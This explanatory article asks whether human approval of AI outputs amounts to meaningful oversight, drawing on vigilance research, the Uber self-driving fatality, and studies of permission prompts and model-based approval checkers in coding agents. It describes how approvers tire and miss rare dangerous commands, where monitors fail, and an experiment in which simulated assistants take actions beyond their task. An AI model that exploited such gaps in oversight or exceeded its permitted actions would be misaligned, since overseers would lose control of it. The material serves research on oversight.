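# Is a Human Approving AI Outputs Meaningful Oversight?

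## What it means for a person to approve a machine's output

Human approval is a common safeguard for artificial intelligence (AI). A system proposes something, such as a change to a program, a diagnosis or a shortlist of job applicants, and the proposal takes effect only after a person approves it. Engineers call this arrangement a human in the loop. Companies offer it as reassurance, and the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. But if the person accepts whatever appears on the screen, their approval adds a delay and a signature and leaves the results much the same.

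The doubt is sharpest in software. Much AI-written code has already passed automatic checks, such as software tests, when it reaches its reviewer. Critics compare this reviewer to the passive supervisor of a self-driving car, who is nominally in charge but rarely able to help. An Uber test car had such a supervisor when it struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The comparison is inexact because a code reviewer has time to intervene, and could in principle run the code, take it apart or rewrite it. But reviewers do not always use that time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents came to assume that code was correct once it passed its unit tests, which are small automatic tests of a program's separate parts.

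### Approving, watching and setting limits

Strictly speaking, the self-driving car is an example of a different arrangement, called "human on the loop", in which the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The action goes ahead if the watcher does nothing, but not if an approver does nothing. That difference is the main advantage of approval, and it shrinks quickly when the approver clicks "accept" every few seconds.

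People can also set limits in advance and let the machine run within them. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) give the example of a fuel injector pump, which works too fast for anyone to oversee. Its designers build the limits into the control system, so nobody has to be there to enforce them. This works if the designers understand the whole system and can specify every situation in which a limit has to apply. Manheim and Homewood conclude that otherwise somebody has to exercise judgement while the system is running.

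They are wary of what often passes for that judgement. A person whose job is to approve a decision the computer has already made may supply only a "veneer of human oversight", because nobody built the system to act on a different answer. That is a design fault, but rubber-stamping, which means approving outputs without examining them closely enough to tell good from bad, can also happen in a well-designed system because the reviewer is tired, is acting out of habit, or has seen two hundred fine outputs in a row.

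### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the most explicit account of what a person needs to oversee a machine effectively. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing and take its main purpose to be reducing risk. They define an overseer as effective if and only if four conditions hold.

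The overseer must have causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks this power if the stop button is broken or the workplace routinely ignores objections. The overseer also needs epistemic access, which means enough knowledge of the situation to tell that something is going wrong and which action would help, but not perfect knowledge. The overseer needs self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes keeping their attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues illustrate its absence with a job overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Finally, the overseer must have fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly. A hiring manager who must both find the best candidates and police the software's fairness may have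 conflicting intentions.

The first three conditions together are, for Sterz and colleagues, what makes a person morally responsible for an outcome. The consequence is uncomfortable for anyone who appoints an approver mainly to have someone answerable. If the approver could not have known that an output was bad, or could not have stayed alert enough to notice, then on this account the responsibility never passed to them, whatever the form with their signature on it says. (When the law counts a sign-off as a decision is another matter.)

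Designers can influence some of these conditions more than others. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the same framework, says that an interface may not stop people with bad intentions from overseeing badly, though more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each condition is enough in a given setting, so it helps to include the result in the definition. Meaningful oversight is oversight by a person who can recognise bad outputs, has the time and power to stop them, and stops enough of them to change results.

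### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

Most of the problems involve self-control and epistemic access, and psychologists have studied the reasons since the Second World War. British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more blips on their screens as a flight went on, although they were thoroughly trained and had good reason to care. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised what became known as the clock test.

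In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes how a pointer moved round a blank white face by one equal step each second. It skipped a step 12 times every 20 minutes, or in about 1% of seconds, and participants had to report each skip. They missed more skips after the first half hour and did not recover as the session went on. A break restored their performance completely, and a telephone message urging them to try harder improved it sharply. Warning them to be especially alert while a plotted aircraft crossed a supposed danger zone made no difference.

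Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare events during a long watch the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter published by the US National Academies, puts Mackworth's drop at only about 10% after 30 minutes, with a slower decline over the rest of a two-hour session. In some experiments with very complex displays, detection declined little or not at all over several hours, although observers missed signals throughout. Reading code is more like monitoring those displays than watching a pointer, so the clock test is weaker evidence about code reviewers than about safety drivers.

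The same chapter has a finding that applies more easily to reviewing AI outputs. In signal detection theory, an observer may miss a signal because they can't tell it from the background, or because they notice it but require more evidence before reporting it. In many vigilance studies, observers remained just as able to distinguish signals but came to require more evidence, perhaps because they learned that signals were rare. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of good outputs has also learned that bad ones are rare, a conclusion that is hard to resist partly because it is reasonable.

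People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images in a task resembling baggage screening, and varied how often a target was present. Searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the same pattern with driving hazards, mammograms and skin lesions.

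Suppose those miss rates held for a reviewer of 1,000 outputs. If 100 were bad, the reviewer would stop 84 and miss 16. If the machine improved until only 10 were bad, the reviewer would stop 7 and miss 3. The better machine is still preferable because fewer bad outputs get through, but the reviewer contributes far less and misses a larger share of the bad outputs.

Expertise does not remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session. The specialists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in daily practice than in that session, where cancer was common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* says airport screeners are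 also affected and calls the effect stubborn.

People miss very rare targets even more often. In a game about spotting illegal items, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Researchers disagree about why. Early accounts held that searchers become more willing to answer "nothing there". *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes a simpler explanation, that their thoughts drift off the task.

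In all these experiments people search unaided. A machine that has already given its answer adds two problems, automation complacency and automation bias. Automation complacency is watching a machine less closely because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey, who reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that it occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as happens in most offices. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence, which the reviewer may already have, shows it is wrong.

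As Sterz and colleagues point out, it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere when a system performs well, and a long run without bad consequences can lead to what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". Making people think about a case before they see the machine's answer is a partial remedy. It seems to reduce the answer's influence on them, though they like the system less as a result.

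### Why an approval rate proves little

An organisation that wants to know whether its approvers are rubber-stamping needs the catch rate, the share of bad outputs that they stop. It will probably start with the approval rate, the share of all outputs that they approve, because any log of decisions contains it, but the approval rate is not a substitute for the catch rate.

Suppose two reviewers each receive the same 1,000 outputs, 30 of which are bad. One examines them carefully and blocks exactly those 30, while the other blocks 30 at random. Both approve 97%, which is close to a rate observed among users of AI coding tools.

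| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs approved | 970 (97%) | 970 (97%) |
| Bad outputs stopped | 30 | about 1 |
| Bad outputs approved | 0 | about 29 |
| Good outputs blocked | 0 | about 29 |
| Catch rate | 100% | about 3% |

The random reviewer blocks 3% of all outputs, so on average they stop 0.9 of the 30 bad ones (0.03 × 30), and there is roughly a 40% chance that they stop none. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove negligence, since a perfect reviewer of a good machine will approve nearly everything, nor does a lower rate prove care. The catch rate can also mislead on its own, because a reviewer who blocks every output catches 100% of the bad ones.

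Measuring a catch rate is harder because somebody has to know which outputs were bad. Evans and colleagues planted cases whose answers they already knew. An employer could similarly plant code with known faults.

### Situations unlike the training data

Even if people are poor at catching rare errors in familiar work, the strongest reason offered for keeping them is that they may help with unfamiliar work. A situation is out-of-distribution when it is unlike those a system learned from, which makes the system's past accuracy a poor guide. For example, a program trained on five ordinary years of a supermarket's sales may forecast each week's sales to within a few per cent. If a pandemic lockdown then begins, that record is almost no guide to the accuracy of its next forecast. The store manager has never seen a lockdown either, but has heard the news and can work out that people will be cooking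 at home.

Automatic checks have the same weakness as the forecast, because people write each test to catch a failure they can foresee. AI agents carry out many steps on their own, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that because developers design them to be flexible, nobody can list every sequence of actions or every failure beforehand. Manheim and Homewood also leave such cases to human judgement where limits are incomplete. An approver would then be more useful for noticing strange cases than for rechecking ordinary ones.

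In deferral, a machine identifies cases that need human judgment and passes them to a person instead of deciding them. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a classifier produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability. If the set holds one answer, the machine proceeds with it. If it holds several, a person picks from them, which improves accuracy on certain tasks. But the guarantee depends on new cases resembling old ones, so it is least dependable in the lockdown week, when the program may assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

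Sterz and colleagues call it a "hope" that people do better in such cases. The classic argument for doubting it comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants and flight decks. She argues that designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that were too hard to automate. They also ask the operator to check a computer that they installed because it makes better decisions than the operator does, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

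Automation also erodes the skills that operators need for hard cases. Experienced operators bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while novices overshoot and correct. An expert who has only monitored for years may have become a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people more easily recall what they use often. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who steps in only when an alarm sounds lacks that feel and must act on very little information, when something is already wrong and the right response is probably unusual.

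Bainbridge argued mostly from reasoning and a handful of studies, and a code reviewer can have more time than a plant operator responding to an alarm. Her point about practice still applies without the time pressure, because reviewers who no longer write code lose the exercise that taught them to spot errors in it. Simulators help only in part, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so Bainbridge advised training general problem-solving instead of set responses. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators so rarely have to step in.

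## The safety driver in Uber's self-driving test car

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. She died at the scene. The car belonged to the self-driving division of the ride-hailing company Uber, which was testing its software on public roads. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat behind the wheel as the "vehicle operator". Uber's rules required her to watch the road, keep her hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. The car did not need her approval for anything, so she was "on the loop" rather than "in the loop".

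The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had the car's sensor logs, video from a camera pointed at Vasquez, and records of what her phone had streamed. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses this evidence to reconstruct the crash to fractions of a second.

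### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | Nothing detected yet | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead, as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar (laser ranging) detects an unknown object, predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, predicted to stay still | Looking down |
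| 3.9 | Vehicle, predicted to drive along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, predicted to ride along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; too late to steer round it; suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
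| about 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Steers left, at 39 mph |
| 0.7 after impact | Off | Brakes |

The Tempe police said she looked back at the road even later, half a second before the crash, according to *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu* (Sperling, 2018).

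The car's sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but its software failed to predict where she would go. The software predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions, but discarded those positions whenever it changed the type. Each time it reclassified Herzberg as she crossed the road, it lost the record of her movement. The software also did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing. It could still use a person's speed to predict such a crossing, but only if it had consistently tracked them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

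Any ordinary driver who was watching the road could have handled this situation, although the software could not. It required no unusual skill or instinct for strange cases. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing between junctions, and their training had included motorised dummies that stood in for pedestrians.

### How one person became the last safeguard

Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for no reason. They therefore defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the danger remained, it braked to its limit only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise,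 it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

The design depended on Vasquez from the start of that second, 1.2 seconds before impact, but the first warning came only 0.2 seconds before impact. Removing the delay alone would have achieved little, because braking needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum at the permitted rate of increase.

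The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Volvo and Uber, the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In the simulations, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

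Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. Its braking system was also specified to handle pedestrians only when the car was travelling at up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed for most of the approach. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course at the correct speed, using a dummy with a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber also resolved the technical conflict between the two systems by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system's braking commands took priority, and it left Volvo's system on.

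Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, a driver and a passenger who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler, gave both jobs to the driver, and used the freed staff to run more cars. The passenger had also watched the road and, in the NTSB's view, reminded the driver of their role. Without a passenger, the driver had to look away from the road now and then to use the tablet. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought the managers had also become complacent, dropping the second person because the tests were going so well.

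Managers seldom used the inward-facing cameras to check on operators, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible breach. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, and they retrained nine and dismissed nine. Finding so many offenders with so little checking should have suggested that phone use was common. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department or dedicated safety manager.

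### What an attentive operator could have done

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Four nights later, at the same hour, a police officer driving the same car towards the spot could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. The radar had detected Herzberg while the car was on a bend, where drivers rarely scan beyond their own lane, so investigators did not assume that a good driver would have noticed her that early. The car came out of the bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet away, as Herzberg was entering the neighbouring lane. A driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped short of her. The NTSB was uncertain when a driver would first have seen her, so it estimated that an attentive operator had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond.

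Vasquez had about one second before impact. Based on the speeds in the log, the car was then about 60 feet from Herzberg and needed about 65 feet to stop under full braking, even if she had braked instantly.

In the same report, however, the NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and said that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. She looked down towards the console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads that night. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap before the crash. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash.

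If a hazard had appeared at a random moment on that trip, there was about a one in three chance that she would have been looking down. An attentive person could have saved Herzberg, but that is a weak defence of the arrangement, because Uber assumed the operator would be attentive, and that assumption was the one most likely to fail after dozens of uneventful laps.

Complacency is only part of the explanation. Mackworth's subjects missed signals they were trying to see, whereas Vasquez was looking elsewhere. The NTSB described her 26.5-second look as deliberate. An operator whose mind wandered but whose eyes stayed on the road might still have noticed a woman crossing under street lights. Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer, Vasquez had causal power, and she would have had epistemic access if she had looked. Either her self-control or her intentions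 failed, and footage of where she was looking cannot show which.

### Takeover times and driver monitoring

Takeover time is how long a person takes to assume control after getting a warning or seeing a hazard. The logs contain two measurements of it for Vasquez. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. In the crash, she began to steer about one second after looking up and braked at about 1.7 seconds.

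The driver took three seconds to respond to the routine warning. That is longer than the 2.5 seconds' notice Volvo's system would have given her, and 15 times the notice Uber's alert did give her. At 44 mph, a car travels about 65 feet every second. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one driver on one night and a routine handover allows a slower response than an emergency does, but it gives a sense of scale. She responded reasonably quickly once she looked up, and responding earlier would have helped much more than responding faster.

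Driver monitoring is meant to make drivers respond sooner by detecting when they have stopped watching the road. After the crash, Uber fitted a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver has looked away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. With a three-second threshold, such a system would have chimed repeatedly before the car got near Herzberg, because seven of Vasquez's glances away from the road in the last three minutes lasted at least that long. Her final glance began about six seconds before impact, so the chime would have left her about three seconds to respond. A five-second threshold would have left her about one second, the same as she had without the system.

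On those figures, monitoring would have helped most well before the emergency, by interrupting the habit and alerting a supervisor to it. But the camera only measures where the eyes point, and a driver can face the road while thinking about something else. The NTSB said only that the combination of the camera and the return of a second operator "begins to address" Uber's poor oversight. Uber restarted tests on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, so its later driving could not show much about the value of these measures in a crash like this one.

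The NTSB had raised the issue of driver monitoring before the Tempe crash. In 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a lorry near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The NTSB later recommended that six manufacturers find better ways to detect when drivers were not engaged and alert them. Most replied with plans to do so. Federal guidance only encouraged companies testing automated cars to consider whether monitoring drivers would be reasonable.

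### Who took the blame

The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also listed Arizona's light supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

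Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

Before any of that happened, Elish (2019) had used the safety driver's case in *Moral Crumple Zones* as an example of a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it, and so protects the system's reputation. Elish's earlier example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The press blamed the operators, who had made serious mistakes. But the control room had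 no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator tank, and the operators were misled by the substitute they relied on.

Elish expects this to happen most readily right after a highly public accident, before anyone has had time to trace the causes. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Those accidents became public only after months of inquiry, and by then investigators had blamed the manufacturer. Within days of the crash in Tempe, television stations were replaying the film of Vasquez looking down, and the city's police chief had told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that he would not rule out charges against the driver.

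One objection is that Vasquez broke clear rules. Uber banned phones at the wheel and could fire drivers who used them. She had completed three weeks of training. As she left the garage that night, she drove past a poster of a driver staring at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait", according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022). Arizona law also forbids drivers from watching video. A prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", Newsday reported.

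Her lawyers disputed part of this. They said the television show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her knee. If so, Uber's software was part of the distraction, but she was still not watching the road. She had earlier told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but its log showed no interaction at the time. Her lawyers also argued that a crash was only a matter of time because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

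Vasquez fits Elish's description less well than the operators at Three Mile Island. They were reading misleading instruments, whereas she had an unobstructed view and a working brake pedal, so it is hard to say that her control was limited in the seconds before the crash. Elish's idea is better for explaining how the authorities divided the blame than for defending what she did. She had no say over the braking rules, Volvo's system or the empty passenger seat. Uber changed all three within nine months, and her conviction played no part in those changes. Uber's own simulation suggested that the new software would have recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

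### Supervised driving in late 2026

Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5 on a scale from the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must watch constantly. At Level 3, the person may stop watching but must take over when the car signals them to. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within a defined area or set of conditions. Uber was aiming for Level 4, but during testing its operators had to watch constantly, as at Level 2.

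Many private motorists now do much the same job. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system can navigate, change lanes and park, but the company says a driver must supervise it. In practice, that makes it a Level 2 system, despite its name. Its users have no employer to train them for three weeks or review video of their behaviour.

Tesla has long held that responsibility stays with the driver. In 2015 it proposed that the driver approve each automatic lane change by using the turn signal. Elish quotes its chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying that the steering software released that year was "not a case of abdicating responsibility". Prosecutors have taken a similar view. In 2022 they charged a driver with vehicular manslaughter after his Tesla, on Autopilot, ran a red light in California and killed two people. Newsday reported that this was believed to be the first felony case against someone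 using a partly automated driving system.

Regulators have also investigated the driving system itself. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with FSD. It was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to 新华社's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a dispatch from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. In six of the crashes the car had entered a junction on a red light. Tesla did not comment, but it updated the software that week. The investigation was a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to a recall if NHTSA finds an unreasonable risk.

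Fatal crashes have continued. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla's data showed its driver assistance was engaged when a car crossed a median and killed a man. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further cases from federal filings. The public versions of these records are redacted, so it is difficult for outsiders to reconstruct a crash as the NTSB did in Tempe. Such reconstruction matters because knowing that the system was engaged does not establish who or what was at fault. In another fatal crash, NTSB investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

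The alternative to supervising drivers better is to stop relying on them. Elish recounts that Google's self-driving project changed direction after deciding it could not solve the "handoff problem", because it saw no reasonable way to let the car do nearly all the driving and give a human only the hardest moments. Tesla is now removing the safety monitors that its robotaxis carried at first. Musk announced in January 2026 that the company would remove those in Austin, Texas. According to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, signs that the whole Austin service was running without monitors appeared only seven months later. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, also presented this only as a possibility.

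In September Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than one million miles without supervision, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). One million miles is too few to show much about deaths, since people in the United States drive roughly 100 million miles for each road death. In October NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that the robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes among an estimated 1,000 vehicles, and the agency had not yet decided whether the complaint had merit.

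Some of those vehicles are Cybercabs, which Tesla put into commercial service in Austin on 3 September. They have no conventional steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so passengers can't steer and any human help has to come from outside the car. Tesla certified that Cybercabs meet every applicable federal safety standard, and on the same day NHTSA opened an inquiry into how the company had reached that conclusion (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

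## Permission prompts in AI coding tools

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on a computer. A developer gives it a task, such as fixing a bug, and it reads and edits the project's files, runs commands and responds to the results until it finishes. Some commands can do lasting damage that leaves no trace in the finished code. For example, a mistaken command can delete a colleague's work or upload a password to a public website.

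A permission prompt pauses the agent before it runs a command, shows the developer the command, and lets them allow it, refuse it, or allow every command of that kind from then on. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, required approval by default for every file write and shell command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The developer is therefore in the loop and has no time limit for answering.

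The number of prompts wears people down. A developer may face dozens or hundreds a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and users approve 97% of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". By the summer of 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with no permission checks.

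Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which a second language model does most of the approving. The agent can read files freely, and can edit files inside the project without a check because developers can review and undo those edits later. Other actions, including most shell commands, go to the second model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first one flagged. After a block, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

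Auto mode moves the developer from "in the loop" to "on the loop" for most of a session. Anthropic made it the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan in later versions. To justify the change, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how many dangerous commands people stop.

### The study with 1,053 testers

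Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm. Anthropic then compared the answers with the checker's decisions on the same commands.

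The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%, while the checker blocked 937, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reported that the checker blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that the checker allowed. These figures imply that both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
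| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the person and the checker allowed it, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the checker alone and 76 points more than the person alone.

The reason is that a second check can only stop what the first one let through. If *c* is the catch rate of the first check, and *s* is the share of its misses that the second check stops, then

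combined catch rate = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *s*

With the checker first, this gives 0.890 + 0.110 × 0.052 = 0.896. The important number is *s*, which can differ greatly from the second check's overall catch rate. The testers caught 13.6% of all planted commands but only about 5% of those that the checker missed. If the two kinds of miss had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116 commands instead of six. Commands that got past the checker evidently tended to get past people too, perhaps because they looked less alarming.

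A person with a poor overall catch rate could still be useful for catching what the checker misses. If the testers had stopped half of the checker's misses, the combined rate would have been 94.5%, whatever they did with the other 937 commands. To learn whether its human approvers add anything, an organisation therefore needs to test the approvers and the checker on the same cases, because separate catch rates do not show how many of the misses overlap.

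### Fatigue and limited attention

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Each tester met only one planted command, so these figures compare different people at different points in a session and do not show how any one person's performance changed. Still, the pattern fits what developers call approval fatigue, in which people pay less and less attention to what they approve.

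If attention runs out, asking about more actions can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this. It starts with 125 agent actions, mostly hard cases, of which Turan labelled 83 as needing a person's approval or an outright block. A program gives each action a risk score. Actions above some threshold go to a human reviewer and the rest run automatically. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action depends on *ℓ*, the number of requests so far:

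*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *C* is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first *C* requests. Each further request lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan then varied the threshold for requesting approval. The best setting lies between requesting it too rarely, which lets dangerous actions run without review, and requesting it so often that the reviewer is exhausted by the time a dangerous action comes up.

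| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No people took part in this simulation. As Turan acknowledges, the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, and the labels of what counts as dangerous are one person's judgement. The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is more doubtful. Anthropic's testers caught only 17% of the planted commands early in a session, and their catch rate later fell to 5%. That is a fall of about 70%, not far from the 80% that Turan assumed, but it started from a much lower level. For people like them, rationing the prompts could recover about 12 percentage points at most. The larger problem is that they hardly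 examined the commands even at the start.

People can do far better than that in other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. They read plain descriptions instead of shell commands and had no other work to do. More than a third of the requests should have been refused, and people find common targets much more easily than rare ones.

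A second group in the same study saw only ten requests, because a model had already cleared eight harmless ones. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach, so showing them fewer prompts did not make them noticeably better at judging the rest. This result is consistent with Turan's model if 18 requests are too few to tire anyone. The overreaching actions were also milder than Anthropic's planted commands. One was buying travel insurance for $12, which some participants may have wanted.

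### What developers report about their own habits

Surveys can show how people approve actions in their real work, but they rely on self-reports. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the figure ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

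Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% compared with 67%, a difference that could be due to chance). Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to do this than those who did not (70% compared with 43%). That difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts.

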